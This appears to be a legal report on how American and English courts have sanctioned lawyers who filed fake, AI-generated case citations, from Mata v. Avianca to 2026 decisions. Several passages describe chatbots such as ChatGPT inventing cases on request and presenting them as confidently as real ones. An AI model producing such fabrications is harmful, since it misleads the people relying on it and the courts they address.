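# How courts have used their existing powers against the misuse of AI

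## The powers courts had before AI: costs, sanctions, contempt and referral

In a 2024 claim against the London Borough of Haringey, a barrister cited a decision called *El Gendi v Camden* as authority that a council breaches its duty if it does not house a homeless applicant while it reviews his case. The High Court found in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that no such decision exists and that the reference number she gave belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

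A fake citation is a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Courts saw few of them before 2023 but have seen many since, because chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text), produce them and people file them unchecked. A fake citation generated by a model is usually called a hallucination. Judges have mostly used their existing powers rather than wait for new legislation. They have ordered lawyers to pay costs, fined them, thrown out filings and sometimes whole claims, considered contempt of court, and reported lawyers to the bodies that license them.

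A language model invents cases because it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. In a 2023 warning that the High Court later quoted, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, similarly said that the models anticipate what text should come next and have no concept of "reality". Legal citations are easy to continue in this way because they follow a rigid pattern (two parties, a year, a court, a number) that appears many times in the training text. The model can therefore fill in a council that plausibly gets sued over housing and a number of the right length. But it often has no firm memory of any one minor case, which may have appeared in its training text only once or twice. Unless the tool also searches a case-law database and checks the result, nothing in the process separates a remembered case from a well-formed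 guess, and the model presents both with the same confidence. The same weakness produces misrepresented authority, meaning a real case cited for a point it does not support.

### Inherent power

Inherent power (English lawyers also say inherent jurisdiction) is the authority a court has because it is a court, without a statute granting it, to control its own proceedings and those who take part in them. The argument for it is that a court could not do its job if it could not keep order, discipline the lawyers in front of it or enforce its own orders. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way as early as 1812. Its leading modern decision, *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc* (1991), collects the powers that later judges recognised on the same basis. Federal courts can decide which lawyers may practise before them and discipline those they admit. They can also punish contempt, dismiss a suit that the claimant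 has stopped pursuing, investigate whether someone has defrauded them, and set aside a judgment that a party won by fraud. A law review note on the decision, also titled *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc*, says the power to make a party pay legal fees for litigating in bad faith "purportedly" comes from the English courts.

Congress can limit the power of the lower federal courts because it created them. But the U.S. Supreme Court does not lightly assume that Congress has done so, and in 1991 it found that no existing statute or rule had limited the power.

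People often use "inherent powers" loosely, as this report does, for everything a judge can do to a lawyer who cites a fake case. Rule 11, the main American tool, is a procedural rule. Section 1927, another American tool, is a federal statute, and wasted costs orders in England and Wales rest on an Act of Parliament. Strictly, the inherent powers are the general power to discipline lawyers, the American power to punish bad faith, and contempt, though an English statute caps the sentence for contempt. The difference matters most in the United States, where a judge can act on carelessness alone under a written rule but must find something worse to shift legal fees under the inherent power.

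### Rule 11

Rule 11 applies to civil cases in the US federal courts. A lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, must sign every pleading and motion. Under the current rule in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, anyone who presents such a paper certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A fabricated case provides no such basis, and a reasonable inquiry would at least include looking up the cases cited. The text in the University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025) matches the wording that took effect in December 2007, so the rule American judges have been applying to the misuse of chatbots reached its present form fifteen years before ChatGPT.

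The standard is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed the chatbot has still broken the rule. An earlier version allowed discipline only for wilful violations, but the drafting committee removed that condition in 1983 because judges had found the old standard confusing and were reluctant to act on it. In its 1993 note to the rule, the committee explained that it wanted to rule out any "empty-head pure-heart" excuse for patently frivolous arguments. Sincerity matters when the judge chooses a sanction. The judge may then consider whether the conduct was wilful or negligent, whether it was a single lapse or a habit, whether the person has legal training, and how much money would deter someone of their means.

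An opponent who wants sanctions must write a separate motion describing the offending conduct, serve it on the other side, and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the challenged filing during this period, known as the safe harbour, she may not file the motion. Otherwise she can file it, and after the lawyer has had a chance to respond, the court may order him to pay some or all of the legal fees that resulted directly from the violation. This procedure is poorly suited to fake citations, because the opponent has usually spent hours looking for the case before she serves the motion, and the lawyer can still escape the motion by removing the citation.

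A judge can also act unprompted by issuing a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer to explain why specified conduct did not break the rule. There is no safe harbour, so a prompt withdrawal counts in the lawyer's favour only when the judge chooses the sanction. But any money must go to the court as a penalty, not to the opponent for legal fees, and the judge must issue the order before the parties settle or the claimant voluntarily drops the case.

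The 1993 note says that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". From this the federal appeals court in New York concluded in 2003, in a case about the law firm Pennie & Edmonds, that a judge who acts unprompted must find subjective bad faith if the lawyer no longer has the chance to withdraw the paper. The note's drafters may not have intended this result, and the federal appeals court in Boston declined to follow the decision in 2005. So whether the test is objective or subjective can depend on the part of the country and on whether the judge or the opponent raised the matter.

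Rule 11 applies to lawyers, their firms and parties. A firm normally shares responsibility for what its partners and employees sign. A judge cannot order a party who has a lawyer to pay money for a frivolous legal argument, because getting the law right was the lawyer's job. The judge can still strike the paper or dismiss the claim, which may hurt the client far more. The rule sets no maximum dollar amount, but a sanction must go no further than what is enough to deter this person, or others in a similar position, from doing the same. Besides fines, the committee's list of options includes a reprimand, compulsory training and referral, meaning a report to the body that licenses or disciplines the lawyer. The rule covers only papers, so it does not apply to a lawyer who first mentions a fake case aloud at a hearing.

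### Section 1927 and the bad-faith power

Under section 1927 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously" may have to personally pay the excess costs, expenses and legal fees that result. The section does not apply to clients. It also doesn't fit a single careless citation well, because the lawyer must have multiplied the proceedings and done so vexatiously. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough or the judge must find bad faith. The section is much more likely to apply to a lawyer who defends a fake case through two more rounds of briefing than to one who admits the error within a day.

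*Chambers* is the standard example of a case the written rules could not handle. G. Russell Chambers agreed in 1983 to sell a Louisiana television station to a company called NASCO for $18 million, changed his mind, and spent the next three years trying to stop the sale. He put the station's land into a family trust just before NASCO could sue, filed false pleadings, and defied an injunction, for which he was fined $25,000 for contempt. The trial judge found that Rule 11 did not cover most of this conduct because it governs only papers filed in court. Section 1927 did not apply to Chambers because he was not a lawyer. The judge therefore used the court's inherent power to order Chambers to pay NASCO's entire legal bill of $996,644.65 and to disbar one of his lawyers from practice in that court. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fee award by five votes to four.

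Under the majority's conditions, a judge who uses inherent power to make someone pay the other side's fees must find bad faith, unless the person disobeyed a court order. Bad faith is the dishonest or reckless state of mind that many US courts require before they punish in this way. The judge must also give the person notice and a fair hearing, and should ordinarily use Rule 11 or another rule if it is adequate. Rule 11 would therefore ordinarily apply to a routine fake citation. The inherent power is for the lawyer who lies about where the citation came from, or the party whose misconduct runs through the whole case. In such a case the judge may even dismiss the suit, which the Court called a particularly severe sanction but within a judge's discretion.

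*Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger* (2017) concerned how much money a judge can award for misconduct in a lawsuit. The Haeger family sued Goodyear after their motorhome swerved off the road and flipped over, blaming a tyre that overheated at highway speeds. Goodyear withheld heat-test results that the family had repeatedly requested. The family settled, and their lawyer later learned of the tests from a newspaper. The trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million, which covered all the family's legal fees and costs since the company's first dishonest answer. The judge held that the misconduct was so serious that the fees did not have to be linked to it.

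The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a fee award under inherent power is compensation, so it can cover only the fees that the innocent side would not have paid without the misconduct. Anything more is punishment, and a court must provide the protections of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, before imposing it. The trial judge need not audit every line of the bill; an estimate that does "rough justice" is enough, and in exceptional cases the misconduct may account for all of the fees. The Court pointed out that Rule 11 and section 1927 already require the same causal link. A judge therefore cannot use any of these powers to award fees beyond those the misconduct caused, although a Rule 11 penalty payable to the court can exceed the opponent's loss if deterrence requires it.

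### Wasted costs in England and Wales

In England the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, whereas in America each side normally pays its own. An English party who wins can therefore often recover the cost of the time spent dealing with a fake case the other side cited. A wasted costs order makes the other side's lawyer pay instead.

The power comes from section 51(6) and (7) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, in the form that Parliament gave it in 1990. The amendment, as it appears in Hansard's *HL Deb 24 October 1990 vol 522 cc1342-4* (1990), lets a court make a representative meet costs that a party incurred as a result of an "improper, unreasonable or negligent act or omission" by the representative or the representative's staff. It also covers costs that the party had already incurred, if the later misconduct makes it unreasonable to expect the party to pay them. The Court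 of Appeal gave the test its lasting form in *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), and a judge works through it in three stages:

1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. If so, did that conduct cause a party to incur unnecessary costs?
3. If so, is it just, in all the circumstances, to make the lawyer pay some or all of them?

Negligence here means falling short of the competence expected of an ordinary member of the profession, so the judge does not need to find dishonesty. The order compensates rather than punishes, as the Court of Appeal had already held in *Gupta v Comer* (1991), and a lawyer can lose no more than the amount wasted. *R v Simon Mintz* (1999), a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, adds that the judge must settle on a specific sum.

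Two safeguards slow the process down. Civil Procedure Rule 46.8 requires the court to give the lawyer a reasonable opportunity to make written submissions or attend a hearing. Judges must also allow for the fact that the lawyer may be unable to answer in full, because communications between lawyer and client are confidential and only the client can waive that confidentiality. In a passage from *Ridehalgh* reproduced in *Guidance for Wasted Costs Orders*, the Court of Appeal told judges to give the lawyer the benefit of any doubt and to make an order only where the conduct is "quite plainly unjustifiable". This allowance helps a lawyer less than usual when the citation is fake, since no instruction from a client could justify citing a case that nobody has read.

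The bigger weakness is expense. Evans (2001), in *The Wasted Costs Jurisdiction*, studied nine years of reported cases and five years of statistics from the barristers' insurer, and concluded that the procedure costs a lot relative to what it recovers. He thought this was even worse when a judge starts the inquiry on their own initiative.

### Hamid hearings and strike-out

The Hamid jurisdiction is the English High Court's use of its inherent power to call lawyers to account for breaching their duties to the court. It takes its name from *Hamid v Secretary of State for The Home Department*, a 2012 immigration case about lawyers who ignored the procedure for urgent applications. Sir John Thomas, who presided, warned that the court "will not hesitate" to report such lawyers to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The High Court explained in 2018 that a judge who concludes that a lawyer has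 acted improperly may record this in an order, and that the papers then go to the High Court, where the lawyer has to explain what happened.

The Hamid power has no fixed mental element. It depends on a breach of duty, and how the breach came about affects the court's response. The power also has no set scale of penalties. The judges can criticise the lawyer by name in a public judgment, refer the lawyer to the regulator, or use their separate powers over costs and contempt. Referral can be more serious than a fine, because the regulators and their disciplinary tribunals can end a career, which no costs order can do.

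Under Civil Procedure Rule 3.4 a court may strike out a statement of case that abuses the court's process or is otherwise likely to obstruct the just disposal of the case. This penalises the litigant, who loses all or part of the claim or defence without a trial. Judges are wary of striking out a case where a fair trial is still possible. In *Fairclough Homes v Summers* (2012) the UK Supreme Court held that a judge could strike out a dishonestly exaggerated injury claim even after the trial, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and it let Mr Summers keep the damages for his real injury. A fake case in a legal argument is usually easier to remedy than an exaggerated claim, because the judge can ignore it and decide the point on the real authorities.

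### Contempt and the criminal law

Contempt of court is deliberate interference with the administration of justice, or disobedience of a court order. Anyone can commit it, including a person who runs a case without a lawyer. Putting false material before a court, intending the court to treat it as genuine, may be contempt. The High Court relied on a 1951 precedent, *R v Weisz*, in which the claimant disguised an unenforceable gambling debt as an ordinary money claim.

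A person is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; negligence is not enough. A lawyer who foolishly trusted the chatbot and never checked is therefore not in contempt, but one who searched for the case, failed to find it and filed anyway is. The lawyer who did not care whether the case was real is the hardest to place. Indifference to the truth can amount to having no honest belief, but from the outside it looks much like carelessness, and contempt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

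Part 81 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs contempt proceedings. The court, one of the government's Law Officers, or anyone with a sufficient interest (usually the opponent) can start them. If a court thinks that someone may have committed a contempt, it must consider starting proceedings, but it may decide that they are not the right response. The maximum sentence on any one occasion is two years in prison, and the court can impose a fine instead.

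Perverting the course of justice is a more serious offence than contempt, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court that suspected it would send the papers to the police. The only such case over a fake authority did not involve AI. According to *Ayinde*, an English barrister served a 12-month sentence for deliberately getting another person to put an invented case before a court, and the profession disbarred him in 2008.

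### The tools compared on one example

| Tool | Source of the power | Whom it reaches | State of mind | Procedure | Most it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion (US) | Procedural rule | Lawyer, firm, party | None; failure to make reasonable inquiry | Serve motion, wait 21 days, file | Fees that directly result, fine, dismissal, referral |
| Rule 11, judge unprompted (US) | Procedural rule | Same | Same, but bad faith in some courts | Show-cause order before any settlement | Penalty to the court, dismissal, referral |
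| Section 1927 (US) | Statute | Lawyers | Unreasonable and vexatious | Notice and a chance to respond | Excess costs and fees |
| Bad-faith power (US) | Inherent | Lawyers and parties | Bad faith | Notice and a hearing | But-for fees, dismissal, disbarment from that court |
| Wasted costs order (England and Wales) | Statute | Lawyers | Negligence is enough | Three stages; lawyer may make submissions | The costs wasted |
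| Hamid jurisdiction (England and Wales) | Inherent | Lawyers | None fixed; breach of duty | Referral by a judge, then explanation | Public criticism, report to the regulator |
| Strike-out (England and Wales) | Procedural rule and inherent | Parties | None fixed; abuse of process | Application, or court acts unprompted | Loss of the claim or defence |
| Contempt (England and Wales) | Inherent; statute caps sentence | Anyone | Knowledge of falsity, or no honest belief in truth | Two-step decision, then a hearing | Two years in prison |

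If a lawyer cites one fake case and the opponent's lawyer spends 10 hours, at $300 or £300 an hour, looking for it and telling the court that it does not exist, the wasted cost is $3,000 or £3,000.

Under Rule 11, the opponent can recover up to $3,000, and the court may add the reasonable cost of the motion. She gets nothing if the lawyer withdraws the citation within the 21 days allowed. If the judge notices the fake citation first and issues a show-cause order, she gets nothing whether or not the lawyer withdraws it. The lawyer might instead have to pay the court $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how much the judge thinks is needed to deter such conduct. Under Section 1927, she could recover the $3,000 only if the lawyer had persisted and prolonged the matter.

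Under its inherent power, a court would also award 3,000 if bad faith were proved. The *Goodyear* test may reduce that figure. If the opponent spent four of the ten hours answering the underlying legal point, which it would have had to answer anyway, the misconduct caused six hours of work and the award is 1,800. The same limit applies to Rule 11 and to wasted costs, since each covers only what the conduct caused.

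In England the opponent has the easier case on fault, because negligence is enough and the lawyer's failure to check is almost undeniable. But a one-day hearing with one lawyer on each side, each working eight hours at the same rate, would cost 4,800 in total to recover 3,000. A sensible opponent would ask the judge to decide the matter on paper, without a hearing, or would accept a payment to settle it.

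Hamid proceedings, contempt and strike-out would not themselves recover any of the 3,000 for her. The referral could cost the lawyer more than all the sums above combined. Contempt would arise only if something, perhaps a false explanation to the judge, suggested that he had known. If the court struck out the claim, his client would lose the most, despite probably never having heard of the cited case.

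## 2023 and 2024: the first fake citations and the first sanctions

### Mata v. Avianca

The first fake-citation case to become widely known began in February 2022, when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers only two years to sue. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed, almost day by day, what Mata's lawyers did next.

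Steven Schwartz did the legal work. He had practised for about thirty years, but only in state courts, and was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who was, signed the papers. Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy stops the two-year time limit for suing from running. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue the point, and its answer cited no cases. When he then typed requests such as "show me more cases", the chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

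On 1 March 2023 LoDuca filed the result under penalty of perjury. He had reviewed it for style but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and listed seven by name. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did nothing, and later testified that he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

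Castel could not find several of the cases either. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine of them, and warned that he would otherwise dismiss the claim. LoDuca asked for an extra week and lied that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit that Schwartz had written, and attached texts for eight of the nine cases. ChatGPT had generated six of them. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, starts as a claim over the death of one Mr Varghese, turns into a claim by a different Mr Varghese whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent.

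Castel issued a show-cause order on 4 May, and on 25 May Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT but said he had used it to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on 8 June, Castel asked what it had supplemented, and Schwartz agreed that ChatGPT had been his research. Two weeks later, Castel made the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not make them pay Avianca's legal fees, because Avianca had not asked for them, and he did not refer the lawyers to a disciplinary body.

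### Bad faith after the challenge

Under the *Pennie & Edmonds* rule, Castel had to find bad faith before he could impose sanctions on his own initiative. Trusting a chatbot out of ignorance is not bad faith. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," he wrote. Schwartz testified that he had never thought the cases could be made up. If that was true on 1 March, he broke Rule 11 that day, but not in bad faith.

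By 25 April it was much harder to believe that Schwartz thought the cases were real. Under the American doctrine of conscious avoidance, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he is aware that it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief and knew that the judge could not find the cases. He had also looked for the full text of *Varghese* without success, yet he gave the court the excerpts without mentioning any of this. He made things worse with the word "supplement", and with two incompatible stories about screenshots in which ChatGPT confirmed that *Varghese* was real. In May he implied that these answers had misled him, but in June he said that he had asked only after the show-cause order, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

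Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's brief or his own April orders. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, therefore attribute the sanctions to the lawyers' persistence and not to their first use of ChatGPT. That is right about Schwartz but only partly right about LoDuca. Castel held that LoDuca was already in bad faith when he signed the March brief, a finding that a careless check alone would not have supported. LoDuca had made no inquiry at all, and he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

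In 2023 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer fake cases from Google's chatbot Bard, which he too had mistaken for a search engine. Restrepo and colleagues cite his case as an example of a judge declining to impose sanctions for lack of bad faith.

### Two appeals courts, two responses

In July 2023, a month after the *Mata* penalty, a Texas appeals court also encountered fake citations but took no action against the lawyer. Allen Michael Lee was in jail awaiting trial for sexual assaults on a child. According to *Court Notes Apparently Nonexistent Precedents Cited in Brief*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, his bail was $400,000 and he sought release or a reduction to $15,000. His lawyer cited three supposedly published cases that do not exist. The Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2023) noted in its summary that the citations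 lead to the middle of unrelated decisions, two of them from Missouri.

A recent Texas Bar training course led the judges in *Ex parte Lee* (2023) to suspect that a lawyer had used AI. In a footnote, Chief Justice Tom Gray mentioned Castel's show-cause order and the possibility of reporting the lawyer to the State Bar. The court took neither step and did not penalize the lawyer. It rejected the client's only ground of appeal as inadequately briefed and left his bail unchanged.

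In *Park v. Kim*, decided on 30 January 2024, the federal appeals court for New York (the Second Circuit) did refer Park's lawyer, Jae Lee, to its Grievance Panel. She had cited one nonexistent state court decision in a reply brief filed late, in September 2023. The judges could not find the decision and ordered her to send them a copy. According to the MSBA, Maryland's state bar association, she answered that she was "unable to furnish a copy of the decision" and admitted that she had used ChatGPT and not checked the citation. Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* (2024) describes the Grievance Panel as a body that considers discipline such as fines and suspensions. The court also told Lee to give her client a copy of its ruling.

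The Second Circuit was stricter with Jae Lee than the Texas court was with the lawyer before it, although Lee cited one fake case and the Texas lawyer cited three. As far as the published account goes, Lee also told the truth when asked. The Second Circuit had some reason to be stricter, since she filed her brief three months after *Mata*, in the same city's federal courts, when a lawyer could less easily say that she had never heard of the problem. But the main difference seems to be that the Second Circuit demanded an explanation and the Texas court did not. The Second Circuit judges also did not have to decide whether Lee had acted in bad faith, the hardest question in *Mata*, because they referred her to a panel that would look into her conduct.

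By that day, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* had counted thirteen such cases in a year. Some came from people without lawyers, as in *Harber v HMRC* in the UK and, soon afterwards, *Kruse v. Karlen* in Missouri. In February 2024, a Canadian judge dealt with a lawyer's fake cases in *Zhang v Chen*.

### Telling lawyers in advance

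Some judges warned lawyers before anything went wrong. At the end of May 2023, between Schwartz's admission and his hearing, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued a standing order, a general instruction about how lawyers must conduct cases before him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduced the order as first posted. That version required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted text against print law reports or a traditional legal database.

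Starr thought the tools were useful for form divorces and for anticipating judges' questions at a hearing, but not for legal briefs. He wrote that they make up quotations and, unlike lawyers, are not bound by an oath to set bias aside. He later extended the order to people without lawyers and required only one certificate, filed at the start, for the whole case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* covers quotations, citations, paraphrases and legal analysis. Starr warned that he would strike the filings of anyone who did not submit the certificate.

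Other judges followed within days, but their orders differed. Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) covers two from June, including one by Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois. He wanted parties to name the tool and say how they had used it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) found that some judges asked for disclosure, some for certification, some for both and some for nothing new. Judge Stephen Vaden wanted lawyers to identify the passages AI had helped to write and to certify that they had not disclosed confidential information to the tool. Judge Iain Johnston, in Illinois, only reminded lawyers of Rule 11.

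By November 2023 at least 14 federal trial courts had some rule on AI, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023). In June 2024 the judges of the Western District of North Carolina went further than most. They required every brief to come with a certificate that AI had not helped to prepare it, according to Boysen's *North Carolina's Western District Issues AI Standing Order* (2024).

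### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

On 21 November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, posted a draft rule on generative AI that would have been the first from a federal appeals court. Everyone filing a document would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, "including all citations and legal analysis". If the certificate was false, the court could have struck the document and punished whoever signed it. The Fifth Circuit (2024) published the comments it received, from seventeen named people, and Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported objections from more than a dozen lawyers.

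Only a few commenters defended the idea. Peter Wechsler, a Miami lawyer, supported it and attached posts by the legal technology blogger Doug Austin, who thought that Rule 11 ought to be enough but that courts evidently needed "a more blatant reminder". The facts of *Mata* give this view some support. Rule 11 already bound LoDuca, but it does not mention chatbots, and he never asked Schwartz how he had found the cases. He could not honestly have signed a certificate about AI without asking. A false certificate would also have made bad faith easier to prove, because it is a false statement of fact rather than just a bad legal argument. On the other hand, LoDuca had signed a brief under penalty of perjury without reading the cases in it, so he might well have signed a certificate without checking it either.

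Gary Sasso, the president of the law firm Carlton Fields, complained that the rule did not go "far enough". He argued that a junior lawyer could confirm that every case in a ChatGPT brief exists and still miss better cases that nobody had looked for. His firm had banned generative AI from its legal work.

The more common complaint was duplication of existing rules. Joshua Cottle, a San Antonio lawyer, wrote that Rule 11 already covered the problem, and he appended a ChatGPT version of the same argument. Carolyn Elefant pointed out that fake citations are much older than ChatGPT. A footnote in a 1972 Supreme Court case describes a prisoner who, when he ran short of real authorities, invented cases such as *Dogood v. The Planet Earth* and wrote a decision for each. Other prisoners then began citing them. Andrew Lee, an appellate lawyer in New Orleans, thought courts did not need a law of generative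 AI. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's story of a justice of the peace who ruled against a farmer with a broken churn because he could find no statute about churns. Lee listed *Mata*, the Cohen case and a Colorado lawyer who temporarily lost his licence after blaming an intern for ChatGPT's fake cases, and called them anecdotes rather than data.

The argument about discouragement has more force, I think, than the one about duplication, since a redundant rule may do no harm.

 

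The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) compares a lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a whole motion with one who writes his own and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer. Under the proposed amendment, both would have to tick the same box. The second lawyer must therefore accept that judges may distrust his brief, give up a useful tool, or lie, knowing that nobody could catch him. This worry may have been realistic, since the legal news site Above the Law (2023) responded to Starr's order by advising readers against using ChatGPT in court, although the order allowed it if a human checked the text.

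Other commenters asked what the rule covered. Westlaw, the standard research database, had just added generative AI, and Thomas Wright, a Houston appellate lawyer, wondered how anyone was supposed to double-check it. David Coale of Dallas predicted side disputes over whether an opponent had "used" AI, and recalled a Tennessee case in which the parties fought over what double-spacing meant.

Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor in Canada, proposed a way round most of this. They would have had everyone certify that they had checked all citations and legal analysis, with no mention of AI. Their wording keeps the warning and does not single out the careful user. (The Florida Supreme Court chose a similar form of words in 2026, as Bacina, in *Cite Unseen*, describes.)

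In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in a single-paragraph *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*. The judges declined to adopt a special rule "at this time" and added that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. They reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully, but appear to have cited the wrong appellate rule (6(b)(1)(B) instead of 46(b)(1)(B)). Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, and he and Grossman hoped that other courts would follow.

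### What people expected

Much of this rested on an assumption that publicity and better models would end the problem, though people rarely stated it as a prediction. Castel took the press coverage into account when he set the *Mata* penalty and thought Schwartz and LoDuca unlikely to do it again, but he was judging two embarrassed men, not the profession. A New York State Bar Association newsletter, NYSBA (2024), opened its report on *Park* with "I thought we learned our lesson the first time".

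Andrew Lee came closest to saying that better models would solve the problem. He warned that the Fifth Circuit's rule would be "left in the dust cloud of better and more reliable generative AI tools". Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, compared court rules about AI to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Coale was confident for another reason, that courts and opponents "had no trouble detecting false citations" in the recent scandals. But those scandals involved only fake citations that were detected, so they could not show how many got through.

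The Fifth Circuit later gave up the optimistic view. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod still held that the existing rules were adequate for punishing offenders, but wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" despite all the news stories and training courses. Lawyers were now often filing invented quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases.

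## The United States, 2025 and 2026: from fines to lost cases

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming, in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, fined one lawyer $3,000 for drafting a motion full of AI-invented cases and a second lawyer $1,000 for signing it. A year later, in *Kettering Adventist Healthcare v. Collier* (2026), Judge Walter Rice of the Southern District of Ohio wrote that such fines had ranged from $1,000 to $5,000. The *Mata* penalty had therefore stayed near the top of the range for almost two years. From the middle of 2025 some judges went much further, often because they thought small fines had failed. They removed lawyers from cases, suspended them, and in a few instances gave judgment against the client.

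### Lacey and Johnson

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a suit against an insurer, a federal court in California appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master. One of Mrs Lacey's lawyers, Trent Copeland, used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues, some at another firm, without telling them where it came from. Nobody checked the citations. When Wilner queried two of them, the lawyers sent a "corrected" brief that still had at least six other AI errors, LawNext reported. About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way.

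Wilner had found some of the authorities persuasive enough to look up, and he was alarmed that he had nearly included them in an order. In May 2025, under Rule 11 and his inherent authority, he struck every version of the brief, denied Mrs Lacey the evidence she sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 of State Farm's legal fees. He called the lawyers' collective conduct "tantamount to bad faith", but he sanctioned none of them individually because he believed their apologies.

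Two months later Judge Anna Manasco, in Alabama, decided that a fine was not enough. Three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, defending the state's side in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case about prison conditions, had filed two routine motions with five bad citations from ChatGPT. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025), a critique by a retired judge and a law professor, sets out who did what. One lawyer drafted the motions. A partner revised them and added the citations without checking them, against the firm's policy. The first lawyer read the edits for facts, grammar and style, then signed and filed the motions. The head of the practice group skimmed one of them. All three admitted the errors once the judge asked, and the firm checked 2,400 citations in 330 other filings and found no more fakes.

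Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and reported them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to their clients, their colleagues, and the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She counted the firm's repeated warnings to its lawyers against the three, writing that a lapse so "spectacularly unforced" needed "more than a fine and reprimand" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations*, 2025).

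### Is carelessness bad faith?

Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it exempts motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other. She thought the exemption was an accident. The drafters had expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in such motions, but those rules do not cover false statements of law. That left the court's inherent power, which requires more than a failure to check. Her appeals court had held in *Purchasing Power v. Bluestem Brands* (2017) that recklessness alone is not enough. Without direct evidence of bad faith, the conduct must be so egregious that a lawyer could only have committed it in bad faith.

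Manasco found that all three lawyers met the standard. Artigliere and Hamilton accept that the partner who used ChatGPT was plainly in the wrong, but they object that the other two did not know he had used it. They ask whether it is reckless to rely on an experienced partner's edits without rechecking every citation. That is a fair question about the lawyer who signed, but the objection is weaker for the practice group leader. While apologising, he described to Manasco how little he personally did to make sure that his team's motions were true, so he must have known that he was vouching for things he had not checked.

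New York precedent offers some support for treating this as bad faith. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla's list of the forms of bad faith included claiming to know something while aware that one does not. But almost every lawyer who files a fake case has signed a filing that cites a decision he never read. If that alone is bad faith, the bad-faith requirement protects hardly anyone, and little remains of the line that *Chambers* drew between abuse and ordinary carelessness.

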